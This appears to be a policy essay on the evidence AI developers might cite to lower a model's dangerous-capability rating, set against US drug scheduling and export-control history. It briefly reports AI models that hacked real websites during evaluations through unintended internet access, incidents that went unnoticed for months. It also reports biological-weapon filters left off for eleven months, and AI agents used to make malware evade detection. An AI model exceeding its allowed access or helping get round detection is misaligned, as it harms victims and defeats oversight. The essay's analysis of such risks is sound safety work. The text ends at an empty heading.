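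Although eight weeks is long for a trial, it is short for someone planning an attack. A participant who had nearly finished a task when time ran out counts as a failure, but faster progress through the early steps could lead to more completions over six months. Using a safe stand-in could bias the result in either direction. Active Site supplied the laboratory and materials and let participants do the steps as separate tasks. This removed obstacles that would stop many real attackers, but it also removed chances for a model to help. METR reports that nobody yet knows whether such trials understate or overstate the effect of AI in the real world.

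Developers have usually released stronger models by the time a trial ends. Two came out during Active Site's trial, and participants could use them immediately. Their arrival matters less for a downgrade decision than for a release decision, because a downgrade concerns an older model. But participants could also switch between three companies' models, so the trial gives no separate result for Claude Opus 4 or any other model. Even a result for an old model can go out of date as users become more skilled.

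METR proposes running large trials about twice a year and using the results to interpret the benchmarks that developers run on each model between trials. The proposal covers only releases that developers can reverse, which excludes open-weight models such as Beam, because a later trial might show that a model needs stronger safeguards.

### Whether physical work is the real obstacle

Many researchers think benchmarks overstate the danger because a chatbot can't do the physical work. Beam scored 61% on a test of laboratory knowledge about human pathogens, almost twice the 31% that Reflection uses as its expert reference. Yet nine of the ten novices who used it scored zero for their plans. Active Site's result surprised forecasters, who had expected 27% of the AI group and 12% of the internet group to complete the core tasks. Both groups found YouTube more helpful than any single model, possibly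 because videos can show a technique rather than just describe it.

Even experienced scientists seem to get less help from AI with laboratory work. Hall's *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* describes a report by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT, which found that researchers use AI heavily but that it helps less in the laboratory. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* suggests that benchmarks may miss this because many use charts and images that scientists selected for publication, whereas ordinary laboratory work produces failed experiments and ambiguous images.

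The benefit to novices is much clearer for tasks done on a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), novices with AI models beat novices with only the internet on seven of eight sets of biology problems, and beat experts on three of the four sets that had expert scores. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) puts the AI group's accuracy at 4.16 times the internet group's and suggests that AI may help far more with digital analysis than with laboratory work. The models working alone often outperformed the novices using them, so some of the gap between benchmarks and trials comes from the users.

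Writing a protocol falls between these digital tasks and laboratory work. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, a guide from the Washington think tank CSIS, cites a UK AI Security Institute study in which non-experts with a model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol for recovering a virus. Odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, so this doesn't necessarily mean that 4.7 times as many people succeeded. CSIS contrasts this with Active Site's result and argues that someone with a good protocol still needs materials, equipment and practical technique to produce a pathogen.

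But *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, November 2026), a new analysis of Active Site's records, weakens the case that physical skill was the main obstacle. It examined a task in which participants had to choose the right pieces of DNA on a computer and then assemble them by hand. The original analysis counted 56 people in the AI group as having chosen correctly, because the right pieces were among those they requested. Only 12 of them went on to succeed, which made the manual work look like a major obstacle.

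According to the participants' notebooks, many had requested several pieces and then used the wrong ones, and others had chosen the wrong method. Only 29 people had a combination that could have worked, so the success rate at the manual stage may have been as high as 41% instead of 21%. Rodriguez and colleagues traced consequential mistakes to bad advice from the models. They found that 2026 models no longer make several of these mistakes and cope better with poorly written prompts, and they expect that a trial with newer models could show that the models help participants more.

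Beginners also did better at some physical work than the researchers had predicted. Hong and colleagues had expected growing cells to be difficult because people traditionally learn it from a mentor, but more than half of the internet-only group managed it. Machines can also do some of the work. *ABC-Bench* (2026) reports that o4-mini, a small OpenAI model, wrote and ran instructions that made a laboratory robot assemble DNA. Brent and McKelvey (2025), in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, argue that the models of the time could already guide motivated users in developing biological weapons.

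The bottleneck argument is a good reason not to infer a beginner's success from a benchmark score. It is a much weaker reason to lower a current model's rating, because the best laboratory evidence is on models from mid-2025 and does not rule out substantial help even from those. The argument also applies mainly to beginners. A trained biologist already has many of the practical skills, and might gain more from a model's advice because they can recognise its mistakes. A trial with novices could support the claim that a model falls below OpenAI's High threshold, but not that it gives experts little help. METR recommends starting to pilot trials with experts now, although recruiting them would be harder, as would defining success for work that nobody has done before.

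## Records of use, and how drug scheduling weighs them

An uplift trial involves at most a few hundred people. Once a model is in public use, its developer can also cite records of what millions of people did with it, including some who meant harm. If hardly anyone misused it, that may look like a reason to lower its rating.

US drug law is a useful comparison because officials have weighed records of this kind for decades when relaxing controls. The Controlled Substances Act sorts drugs into five schedules. Schedule I is the strictest and covers drugs with a high potential for abuse and no accepted medical use, while Schedule V is the least strict. Officials can move a drug to a lower schedule or remove it from the schedules.

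### How US law relaxes control of a drug

The Attorney General has the power to schedule drugs and delegates it to the Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA). The DEA can start a review itself, and the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) or any interested party can request one. The DEA gathers data and sends it to HHS for a scientific and medical evaluation, which the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) leads with the agreement of the National Institute on Drug Abuse. According to PolicyRisk's *Authority and Criteria for Classification of Substances*, HHS's scientific findings bind the Attorney General, who may not control a drug if HHS advises against it. In AI, the company that sells a model usually both evaluates it and decides its classification.

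Both agencies weigh eight factors, set out in section 811(c) of the United States Code's *Authority To Control; Standards and Schedules* (2024). The factors include how the drug acts on the body, whether people become dependent on it, and how much people have actually abused it. To begin removing a drug from control, the DEA needs substantial evidence that the drug should come off the schedules entirely, and a lack of evidence against the drug is not enough.

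The DEA then publishes a proposal and invites comments. Anyone with an interest may request a hearing, where an administrative law judge hears evidence before recommending a decision to the head of the DEA.

Tightening control can be much faster. If the DEA finds an imminent hazard to public safety, it can put a drug in Schedule I temporarily and complete the full review later. According to its *Scheduling Actions* (2024), the DEA imposed temporary control on the hallucinogen 2C-T-7 on 20 September 2002, extended it a year later, and made it permanent on 18 March 2004. A temporary order expires if the DEA doesn't finish its review in time, whereas the AI companies' precautionary ratings have no such expiry date.

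### Why abuse studies include a drug people already abuse

A new medicine has no record of use, so researchers run a human abuse potential study. They recruit recreational drug users, because people who never take drugs for pleasure might dislike any strong effect. Each volunteer takes a placebo, several doses of the new drug, and a positive control (a drug that people already abuse) on separate days and in random order. Neither the volunteers nor the staff know which is which. The volunteers rate how much they like each effect from 0 to 100, where 50 is neutral.

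In a common design, researchers interpret the other results only if the positive control scores more than 15 points above placebo. The new drug then passes if its score is convincingly less than 11 points above placebo. An uplift trial would need the same kind of equivalence test.

Suppose a new drug scores 3 points above placebo, with a 95% interval from 0 to 6. This is good evidence that people don't much enjoy the new drug if the positive control, a known drug of abuse, scored 30 points above placebo. The same result is worthless if the control scored only 4, because the study couldn't distinguish the control from placebo. To avoid wasting a trial, researchers usually hold a qualifying session first and exclude volunteers who can't tell the two apart.

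A capability test could follow the same order. Testers would run the control model first, with the same time limits and tools, and discard the whole session if that model failed.

### Epidiolex: one step on evidence, one on wording

Epidiolex is a medicine for severe childhood epilepsy. Its active ingredient, cannabidiol, comes from the cannabis plant, so it was in Schedule I when the FDA approved the medicine in June 2018. Because there was no record of prescription use, the scientific case for a lower schedule depended heavily on laboratory work and an abuse study.

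That study used two positive controls: alprazolam, a sedative, and dronabinol, a synthetic version of THC, the main intoxicating substance in cannabis. Volunteers' ratings of 750 mg of cannabidiol did not differ significantly from their ratings of the placebo. They liked the 1,500 mg and 4,500 mg doses slightly more than the placebo, by less than 10 points, but far less than either positive control. The health department concluded that the drug's potential for abuse was negligible. It would have supported removing all legal control of the drug, but an international treaty prevented this. In September 2018, the DEA moved Epidiolex to Schedule V.

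In 2020, the DEA removed Epidiolex from control altogether, without any new finding about the drug. Congress had changed the legal definition of marijuana in December 2018 to exclude cannabis with very little THC, and Epidiolex fell within the exclusion. Doctors could therefore learn something about the drug from the first step but not from this one. A developer that lowers a model's rating should say whether it is doing so because of new evidence about the model or because the rating's definition has changed.

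### Fenfluramine: what 55 million patients could and couldn't show

Fenfluramine had a far longer record of use. The DEA put it in Schedule IV in June 1973, the day after the FDA approved it for obesity. Its manufacturers withdrew it in 1997. A new manufacturer, Zogenix, petitioned for its removal from control in 2018, and the drug returned in 2020, at lower doses, as a treatment for Dravet syndrome, a severe form of epilepsy. The DEA's proposal, *Removal of Fenfluramine From Control*, followed in 2022, and the table shows how it applied the eight factors.

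| Factor | Main evidence on fenfluramine |
|---|---|
| Actual or relative potential for abuse | Few seizures, and little sign of people taking it without medical advice |
| Pharmacological effects | Animals responded to it as they did to a placebo, and high doses mostly felt unpleasant to people |
| Current scientific knowledge | Resembles amphetamines in structure and passes easily into the brain |
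| History and current pattern of abuse | Sporadic anecdotal reports among about 55 million patients in Europe and the US |
| Scope, duration and significance of abuse | 177 reports from forensic laboratories between 1997 and 2021, only eight of them after 2016 |
| Risk to public health | Little risk from abuse, with a separate warning about heart damage |
| Dependence | Four reports of withdrawal syndrome in an FDA database covering 1973 to 1997 |
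| Whether it is an immediate precursor of a controlled drug | It is not |

The DEA (2022) removed fenfluramine from control on 23 December 2022. The decision relied heavily on the record of patient use, because if people enjoyed the drug, abuse would have been common and visible. If one patient in 10,000 had abused fenfluramine, there would have been about 5,500 abusers, and some of that abuse would have shown up in clinics and police seizures. The DEA could also explain why abuse was so rare. Single doses below 80 mg gave people no significant pleasure. Doses of 120 to 240 mg sometimes did, but their main effects were unpleasant and included sedation.

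Other parts of the evidence were weaker. Americans could not get fenfluramine on prescription between 1997 and 2020, so one would expect few police seizures of it in those years even if it were a popular drug. The new trials did not measure physical dependence, because the early ones were too short to produce it and patients with epilepsy could not safely stop the drug abruptly.

The same patients had also shown that a long record of use can miss a common harm. The DEA first proposed to decontrol fenfluramine on 6 May 1997. On 8 July, the FDA warned that the drug was associated with heart-valve damage and high blood pressure in the arteries of the lungs, particularly when people combined it with phentermine, another diet drug. The manufacturers withdrew fenfluramine in September. The FDA said at the time that about 30% of the patients examined by heart ultrasound had abnormal results, although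 they had no symptoms. The harm had gone unnoticed for decades because hardly anyone had performed this test.

The heart damage did not refute the argument about abuse, and the DEA accepted that argument 25 years later. The FDA deals with the heart risk separately, by requiring heart monitoring before, during and after treatment. Reviewers would likewise have to judge an AI model's record one danger at a time.

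### Hydrocodone and marijuana

Congress originally put pure hydrocodone, an opioid painkiller, in Schedule II but put products that combine it with other medicines, such as paracetamol, in the less strict Schedule III. A doctor petitioned the DEA in 1999 to tighten control of the combinations. In 2008 the health department advised leaving them where they were. It changed its advice in 2013, after years of surveys, emergency visits and deaths had shown how widely people abused them, and the DEA moved them to Schedule II in October 2014. By then, US doctors were writing more than 100 million prescriptions for them a year. Evidence from use did eventually lead to a corrected classification, but only 15 years after the petition, and that evidence came largely from people who had been harmed.

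Marijuana has one of the largest records of use of any controlled drug, but that record hasn't settled how the drug should be scheduled. It has been in Schedule I since the Act took effect in 1971, according to JURIST's *US reschedules medical cannabis to Schedule III, easing federal restrictions*. Campaigners first petitioned to move it in 1972. In 1988 a DEA judge recommended Schedule II, but the agency's head rejected the recommendation. The health department recommended Schedule III in 2023, and the DEA proposed the change in May 2024. The DEA called a hearing, but its *Schedules of Controlled Substances* (2026) withdrew the notice and ended those proceedings.

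Part of the dispute is about what counts as evidence. The DEA's older test for accepted medical use required adequate, well-controlled studies. The test the health department used in 2023 gives more weight to doctors' widespread experience with a drug, supported by some credible science. Decades of use therefore help to satisfy the new test, though they counted for little under the older one. Law360's *Marijuana Rescheduling Critics Assail Government's Standard* reports that a DEA attorney argued that opponents could not challenge the new test at the agency's hearing.

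In April 2026, the Justice Department announced an order that immediately put FDA-approved marijuana products and state-licensed medical marijuana in Schedule III (Justice Department, 2026). Taft's *DEA Reschedules FDA-Approved and State-Licensed Medical Marijuana to Schedule III* (2026) notes that all other marijuana, including recreational marijuana, stayed in Schedule I. The order relied on a provision for meeting treaty obligations instead of the usual notice and comment, according to Arnold & Porter's *DOJ Announces Controlled Substances Act Scheduling Changes* (2026). The DEA had used the same provision for Epidiolex in 2018. Nebraska, Indiana and Louisiana challenged the 2026 order in court within a month (*Petition for Review*, 2026).

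The DEA scheduled a new hearing on the rest for 29 June 2026. A federal watchdog later questioned how the DEA and the FDA divide responsibility for scheduling, but the judge refused to reopen the hearing for testimony on the watchdog's report (NORML, *Judge Denies Opponents' Request To Reopen Rescheduling Hearing*, 2026). Both sides had filed their final briefs by 6 November, according to Angell's *DEA And Marijuana Rescheduling Opponents File Final Briefs In Hearing* (2026). The judge's recommendation was still pending in early December.

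Even the partial change has been awkward to apply. Jackson (2026) argues in *DEA's Medical Cannabis Rules Are Working As Intended* that the new federal requirements on state-licensed businesses make sense for a pharmaceutical drug but not for a plant. Epidiolex and fenfluramine are standardised products, but marijuana varies in strength and in how people take it, so evidence about one form may not apply to another.

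### What AI developers record

The closest AI equivalent to these drug records is a developer's own account of misuse. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, including cyberattacks, fraud and biological misuse. In one case, hackers whom Anthropic linked to Russian espionage used AI agents to check whether security products detected their malware and to rebuild it until it went undetected. In another, criminals took more than 2,100 sets of login tokens from over 40 organisations in about 34 hours, with AI agents doing nearly all the work.

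A documented case of this kind can justify a higher rating, because it shows what someone achieved with the model outside a laboratory. The absence of cases is much harder to interpret. Anthropic chose the most notable and novel operations it had found, so nobody can calculate from them how often people misuse Claude. The company also can't report operations it failed to notice. Some of the criminals worked through their victims' AI accounts, using one stolen access key for about three weeks.

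Intent is often unclear as well. KEYT, a California television station, reports that Anthropic reviewed 30 days of activity and found about 35 potentially concerning biology research efforts. The company could not be certain whether the people involved meant harm or were doing legitimate science.

Numbers of banned accounts are even less informative. Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* says the company banned 11.4 million accounts in the first half of 2026, but it does not break down the total by type of harm, and the total includes people who broke the rules on where Claude is available. Anthropic received 398,000 appeals and reversed 42,000 bans, or about 11%, compared with 52,000 appeals and 1,700 reversals, or about 3%, in the previous half-year. A change in the number of bans could reflect more misuse, better detection or more mistakes.

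Incidents involving the models' own behaviour can also go unnoticed. A letter from the Office of Rep. Casar (2026), a US congressman, says that by Anthropic's account the earliest of several incidents during its evaluations happened in April 2026 and went undetected for about three months. Someone consulting the company's incident record at the start of July would not have found it. Anthropic began looking for such incidents two days after OpenAI disclosed a similar failure. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, writes that Anthropic's models had unintended internet access in 141,006 test runs and hacked real websites in three incidents.

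Drug regulators have better sources because much of their data comes from outside drug companies. The laboratories that report seizures to the DEA handle more than 96% of the roughly one million drug cases that state and local authorities analyse each year. AI has nothing comparable, although Anthropic's *Appendix to "Enabling independent research on how people use Claude"* (2026) describes a pilot in which groups from Stanford, Oxford and METR studied how people use Claude. For an open-weight model there may be no record, because people can run it on their own machines.

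### Eleven months without the biological filters

Anthropic uses classifiers, programs that screen conversations and block those that might help someone make a biological weapon. In August 2026, it disclosed that an accident had produced an unusual record of model use without them. According to Anthropic's Risk Report, as described in *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (Constantin, 2026), the classifiers did not run on any traffic from the platforms where contractors rate and test its models. This lasted from May 2025, when Anthropic first released models with these protections, until April 2026.

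About 50,000 people had access to the models, and they generated around 133 million exchanges. The vast majority of these people could hold open-ended conversations with the models. Outside vendors had vetted the users, but many vendors had no screening that could stop even the less sophisticated attackers in Anthropic's threat model. Anthropic thinks someone planning an attack could probably have got a job testing the models for dangerous answers.

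The cause was a setting intended for internal use, which turned off the logging of suspicious conversations as well as the blocking. Anthropic therefore had one of its models, Claude Sonnet 5, read every message that a person had sent in the raw transcripts, and the model flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams, 378 came from testing exercises, and 62 came from neither.

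This record can't rule out that some users would seek help with a weapon, although it is large and comes from people whose conversations no classifier was blocking, which seems to be the evidence a developer seeking a downgrade would most want. Suppose a closer look cleared all 62 transcripts, so that none of the 50,000 people had sought such help. By the rule of three, the true share of people who do could still be as high as 6 in 100,000, or 6,000 people in a service with 100 million users. The share among the general public could be higher, because the contractors were doing paid work and had passed at least some vetting.

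More importantly, the 133 million exchanges measure what contractors chose to ask, and if people never ask for help with a weapon, their conversations don't show how much help the model could give. To measure that, Anthropic would have to look at the conversations in which someone tried hard to get dangerous help, and most of those came from its own testers.

Those testers' conversations can still serve as positive controls for the review. Anthropic knows, or could find out, how many conversations in the archive were deliberate attempts to get harmful biological help. The share of these that Sonnet 5 flagged would give an estimate of the review's sensitivity. The 1,135 flagged conversations from known sources show that the review detects some attempts, but calculating the share also requires the number it missed. The estimate would probably be too high, because a real attacker has more reason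 than a tester to disguise a request or spread it over many conversations.

Anthropic could also run its classifiers on the archived conversations and count how many harmless ones they would have blocked. Biologists could grade the answers to the dangerous requests, which would show how the models respond without a classifier. Mowshowitz reports that Anthropic's main concern was that the accident makes other undiscovered gaps of this kind more likely. That would also be a reason to distrust any claim that an ordinary record of use is complete.

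### A clean record and a rare catastrophe

Fenfluramine's record was informative because when a drug is abused, many people abuse it. But a biological catastrophe might happen once in decades or never. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic puts the high end of estimates for the probability of a catastrophe involving a novel biological weapon at about 1 in 50 per decade, or 0.2% a year.

Suppose there is a 30% probability that a model creates a 0.2% yearly risk of catastrophe and a 70% probability that it creates none. Ten years without a catastrophe would lower the first probability only to 29.6%, because a model that does create the risk has a 98% chance of causing no catastrophe in that time. By the rule of three, it would take about 1,500 years without a catastrophe to bring the upper limit on the yearly risk down to 0.2%.

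A developer could instead look for more frequent warning signs, such as people asking for help with dangerous procedures or obtaining working instructions. The developer would get an answer sooner, but the signs are useful only if it knows how they relate to an actual attack. Many curious people may ask alarming questions without entering a laboratory, and a competent group may ask only questions that look routine.

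### What safeguards hide

Anthropic found only one misuse case involving Fable or Mythos, its most capable models, in which someone copied a model's outputs to train another model. All the other cases involved the Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models. This difference does not show that the most capable models are the least dangerous. Anthropic says safeguards greatly reduce the ability of Fable and Mythos to carry out harmful cyber tasks. Attackers may also have chosen other models because those refused less.

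A clean record of use can mislead if filters were in place when it was collected. Suppose 1,000 people try to misuse a model, filters stop 99% of them, and one in 100 of those who get through causes serious harm. The expected number of incidents is 0.1, so there is about a 90% chance of a clean record. If the developer then lowers the rating and removes the filters, the expected number rises to 10.

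Anthropic said in 2025 that it let some users work with its models without the classifiers, after checking their organisations and security by hand. The classifiers don't affect the record of their use, but these users are the people least likely to cause harm.

One could object that drug regulators also have to judge drugs from records collected under safeguards, and they still manage to do so. Fenfluramine was a controlled prescription drug throughout its first period on the US market. But people widely abused diazepam (Valium) under the same Schedule IV controls, so those controls were evidently not strong enough to hide the abuse of a drug that people enjoyed. Diazepam therefore served as a kind of positive control, showing that abuse could appear in the record despite the safeguards.

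The many cyber cases involving Opus and Sonnet similarly show that Anthropic's monitoring can detect at least some attacks. Biology has no equivalent cases. No AI model is known to have helped cause a biological catastrophe, so nobody knows what such a model's record of use would look like before the catastrophe.

### Where a model differs from a molecule

Fenfluramine was the same molecule in 2022 as in 1973, and the ways it can act on the body are limited. Researchers can learn most of what they need to know about whether people will enjoy it by giving volunteers several times the normal dose. Dose can also limit a drug's effects. The brain-scan tracer that the DEA removed from control in 2022 is related to cocaine, but a scan uses far too little of it to affect the patient's mood.

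A model's weights also stay the same, but what people can do with them keeps growing. In November 2025, Anthropic reported that a suspected state-backed group had used AI to carry out attacks with little human involvement. By September 2026, it had seen the same method in every class of attacker it investigated. By then, anyone could download software, such as PentAGI, that reproduces much of the supporting system. A record of use that ended in early 2025 would have missed this change.

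Drug regulators also have to revisit old conclusions, because people find new ways to take old drugs. Some people crush slow-release tablets, for example, and the combination of fenfluramine with phentermine became popular long after both drugs were on the market. But a new use of a drug still acts on the same human body, while a new tool can let a model do a kind of work it could not do before.

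Slow reviews are also less of a problem for drugs than for AI models. Fenfluramine's second review took more than four years from petition to removal, which is longer than most AI models remain in use. A developer could keep its evidence current by counting only records since the last major improvement in tools, but for a widely used model that might leave just a few months of them.

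## Evidence that others already have the capability, and how export controls use it

A developer that can't show its model lacks a dangerous capability may argue instead that restricting the model no longer makes a difference, because people can get the same help elsewhere. This is an argument about marginal risk, the risk a model adds beyond that posed by tools people already have. If a freely downloadable model would help an attacker just as much, refusals don't stop the attacker, but they still hinder other users.

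Companies that sell controlled goods abroad have made the same argument for decades. US export law calls it foreign availability and has a formal procedure for testing it.

### What a company has to prove

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, licenses exports of goods, software and technology that have both civilian and military uses. BIS's *Foreign Availability Determination Procedures and Criteria* (Part 768 of the export regulations) covers items that the government controls for national security reasons. Anyone may claim at any time that such an item is available abroad. If BIS refuses a company's licence application, the company can also make the claim for that sale within 90 days of the refusal. A technical advisory committee of industry and government experts can certify availability to certain countries, and the Secretary of Commerce can start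 an assessment without a request.

BIS can recommend a finding of availability only if the evidence meets all four criteria in the table. The last column gives the closest equivalent question for an AI model.

| Criterion | Meaning in the regulations | Closest question for an AI model |
|---|---|---|
| Available in fact | The country makes the item or can get it from a third country | Can the people of concern get the other model and run it? |
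| Non-US source | The supplier is outside US jurisdiction | Is the other model outside the developer's control? |
| Sufficient quantity | There is enough of it to make the US control ineffective | Can enough people use it to defeat the purpose of the safeguards? |
| Comparable quality | It is alike in function, technical approach, performance, maintenance, service life and anything else relevant to the control's purpose | Does it give the same help with the dangerous task? |

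Useful evidence includes sales receipts, eyewitness reports of the item in use, a sample of the foreign product, and comparisons by an independent laboratory. BIS usually wants several kinds of evidence for each criterion. It announces the assessment publicly and asks the Defense and State Departments and the intelligence agencies for what they know. The Secretary then decides, within four months if the claim came from a company. The company's role is limited to supplying evidence.

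If the Secretary finds that the item is available, the government normally lifts the licence requirement or approves the sale. The President can override the finding if lifting the control would harm national security. An override lasts six months and can be extended by up to 12 more, and during that time the government must negotiate with the supplier countries to cut off the supply. If the talks fail, BIS must lift the control.

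When the Secretary approves a previously refused sale on this ground, the approval covers only the goods, country and quantity in the application. The Secretary must not let small sales add up to enough to defeat the control. BIS can reopen a finding when the evidence changes in either direction.

Officials seem to have made little use of this. The regulations still list Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania, NATO members since 2004, as countries of concern, and still refer some decisions to COCOM, a Western export-control group that dissolved in 1994. The best-known relaxations of the past 30 years were made through other channels, where the tests of the evidence were weaker.

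### Computers: a threshold that rose nearly a thousandfold

The US government used to control exports of powerful computers according to their speed in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS). A company needed a licence to sell a computer above a set speed to countries such as Russia and China. Presidents revised that threshold seven times between 1993 and January 2002, raising it nearly a thousandfold in total, or by an average factor of about 2.7 per revision.

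The January 1996 revision let exporters sell computers of up to 7,000 MTOPS to civilian buyers in those countries without a licence. Officials relied heavily on a Stanford University study that the Commerce and Defense Departments had commissioned. The study concluded that US-made computers of 4,000 to 5,000 MTOPS were already widely available and impossible to control, and that those of up to 7,000 MTOPS would be by 1997. One reason it gave was that manufacturers lose track of their machines once customers replace them, about two years after a model goes on sale.

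Congress's audit agency, the General Accounting Office (GAO), examined the decision in *Export Controls* (1998) and found that the study had no empirical evidence for its conclusion. The government had also asked for an assessment of what Russia, China and other countries of concern could do with the computers, but the study didn't include one because the data didn't exist. When GAO checked availability itself, it found that subsidiaries of US companies dominated the overseas market and had to obey US controls. Japan, Germany and the United Kingdom had similar controls of their own. According to the testimony in *Export Controls*, US manufacturers reported no sales lost to foreign competitors in the countries of concern.

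The computers in the Stanford study were therefore available mainly because US companies sold them. Their availability might still have been a good reason to give up on tracking them, but it would not have met the regulations' requirement for a non-US source. The President didn't have to meet that requirement, because US law lets a President revise controls without a foreign availability analysis.

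After the change, the number of computer export licences fell from 395 in the 1995 fiscal year to 42 in 1997. Companies then had to judge for themselves whether a buyer was civilian or military. Some computers went to China and Russia without licences, including 17 that illegally reached a Russian nuclear weapons laboratory, and an IBM subsidiary pleaded guilty and paid an $8.5 million fine. Congress partly reversed the policy in a law for the 1998 fiscal year, which required companies to notify the Commerce Department before selling any computer above 2,000 MTOPS to these countries and gave the government ten days to object. The Energy Department did not finish its study of how the computers could help nuclear weapons programmes until June 1998, two and a half years after the controls were relaxed.

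By 2000, there was stronger evidence that high-performance computing was already available outside the controls. GAO's *Export Controls* (2000) reports that people had linked ordinary, uncontrolled computers into clusters of up to 70,000 MTOPS, when the threshold for a single machine was 28,000. GAO called the control system ineffective. But experts at Los Alamos National Laboratory explained that a cluster was harder to run than to build, because its owners had to do by hand much of what a manufacturer's software would have automated.

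The disagreement arose again when the President raised the threshold from 85,000 to 190,000 MTOPS in January 2002. The official justification was that ten named companies would soon sell servers with 32 of Intel's new Itanium processors. GAO contacted all ten and reported in *Export Controls* (2002) that only Unisys was making one by May. The Commerce Department had relied on what the industry told it and had done no foreign availability study. The State Department replied that clustering made control impossible anyway, but a Defense Department analysis had concluded that clusters did not match a purpose-built machine, so the two departments disagreed about what the regulations call comparable quality.

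The new threshold also had little connection to the harm the control was meant to prevent. Computers at or below 190,000 MTOPS could meet 98% of the Defense Department's computing needs. Government nuclear experts had concluded in 2001 that 10,000 MTOPS would already be of significant use to Chinese weapons designers. Defense officials told GAO that they had based the level on the market and what they thought they could control. GAO later reported that by 2006 the government had given up on MTOPS and was replacing the formula.

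### Encryption: availability that officially did not count

In November 1996, President Clinton moved commercial encryption products from the Munitions List, which covers military technology, to the Commerce Department's less strict list. In his executive order, he stated that exporting them could harm national security even if comparable products were available abroad. He also ruled out public or judicial review of the facts about foreign availability, saying it would expose classified information. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) still exempts these products from mandatory reviews of foreign availability.

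Under the 1996 policy, a company could export products with 56-bit keys for two years if it committed to developing key recovery, which would give the authorities a way to obtain users' keys. Longer keys are harder to guess because each extra bit doubles the number of possible keys. In July 1998, the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil liberties group, found a 56-bit key in 56 hours with a machine that had cost less than $250,000. The export limit evidently restricted customers to protection that a determined private group could break. Later that year, the government dropped the key recovery condition for 56-bit products.

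In 1999, researchers at George Washington University counted 805 encryption products from 35 countries outside the United States. At least 167 of them used strong algorithms, and only those are relevant to whether foreign products were of comparable quality. That May, a federal appeals court ruled that export licensing of encryption source code violated free speech, but it later withdrew the ruling to rehear the case. Congress was also considering bills to remove most of the controls. In January 2000, the Commerce Department let companies export retail encryption of any key length to most of the world after a single technical review.

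It is hard to say how much of this change foreign availability caused, because legal and political pressure came at the same time. The government never reversed the decision, and could hardly have recalled the software. The older restrictions were still causing harm in 2015, when security researchers showed that attackers could make many browsers and websites fall back on weak "export-grade" keys, which software still supported because of the rules of the 1990s.

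### Satellites: 15 years under a restored control

The executive branch also moved commercial communications satellites off the Munitions List in stages, finishing in 1996. US manufacturers wanted to launch satellites on inexpensive Chinese rockets. In February 1996, a Chinese rocket carrying a satellite made by Space Systems/Loral crashed just after launch. Loral helped review the cause, and information from the review reached China without the required State Department licence. A House committee investigated whether Loral and another manufacturer, Hughes, had helped China improve its rockets, and potentially its missiles.

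In October 1998, before the committee had reported, Congress returned all commercial satellites to the Munitions List, effective March 1999, and took away the President's power to remove them. The evidence behind this decision concerned what engineers might reveal during a launch, which a foreign availability study would not have covered. A country that can buy excellent satellites from several suppliers can still learn something valuable from a US company's engineers.

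The restored control applied to every commercial satellite, and even to small parts, whoever the customer was. This gave European manufacturers a selling point, because a satellite without controlled US parts could fly on a Chinese rocket. Thales Alenia Space sold satellites on that basis until 2013, when it emerged that a US supplier had misclassified some of their components, so the supposed foreign alternative had depended partly on US technology. In a Commerce Department survey published in 2014, US companies attributed roughly $1 billion to $2 billion in lost sales between 2009 and 2012 to the strict rules. The companies had an interest in reporting a high figure, but there is little doubt that the rules reduced their sales.

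In 2012, the Defense and State Departments concluded that most communications satellites, and less capable imaging satellites, could move to the Commerce list without harming national security. This finding was not enough to change the classification, because Congress had written it into law. Congress gave the President back the power to change it in January 2013, and most of the changes took effect in November 2014, though the ban on exports to China remained.

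### The 2025 rule on model weights

In January 2025, BIS issued the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, which included the first US export control on model weights. The control applied to closed models, whose weights the developer keeps private, if they were trained with at least 10²⁶ operations. The rule exempted open-weight models and any closed model less powerful than the best open-weight one. As open-weight models improved, more closed models would have become exempt without anyone having to apply.

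The Commerce Department announced on 13 May 2025 that it would rescind the rule, two days before companies had to start complying with most of it. The department said the rule would burden US companies and damage relations with dozens of countries it had put in a lower tier. Neither reason concerned what the models could do, so the withdrawal was not a finding that model weights had become safe to export. The withdrawal also meant that nobody found out how the rule's link to open-weight models would work in practice.

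*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures the lag by finding, for each major open-weight model, the first publicly available closed model that had matched its score. When the Chinese company Moonshot AI released the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November 2026, the model was on a par with Claude Fable 5.1, which Anthropic had released 64 days earlier. A control that ended once an open-weight model drew level by this measure would have covered Fable 5.1 for about two months.

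The estimate changes with the date and the task. By 3 December, Kimi was 93 days behind, only because 29 more days had passed since its release. Amazon's Ergo, the best US open-weight model, was 177 days behind. In cybersecurity, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* put the leading open-weight model in October, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, six to seven months behind. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) had tested GLM-5.3's predecessor, GLM-5.2, in the summer. Its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports a lag of four months on short tasks and almost seven on a long simulated attack.

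| Source | What it compared | Open-weight model | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI, summer 2026 | Short cybersecurity tasks | GLM-5.2 | 4 months |
| AISI, summer 2026 | A 32-step attack on a simulated company network | GLM-5.2 | Almost 7 months |
| Barry, October 2026 | Cybersecurity index | GLM-5.3 | 6–7 months |
| Raschka, December 2026 | General index | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 93 days |
| Raschka, December 2026 | General index | Amazon Ergo | 177 days |

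A developer that cited the general index to relax its cybersecurity safeguards could therefore be acting several months too early. All these figures also measure the gap to models that the public could use, and Raschka points out that companies may have reached the same scores earlier with private models.

### When equal scores do not mean equal help

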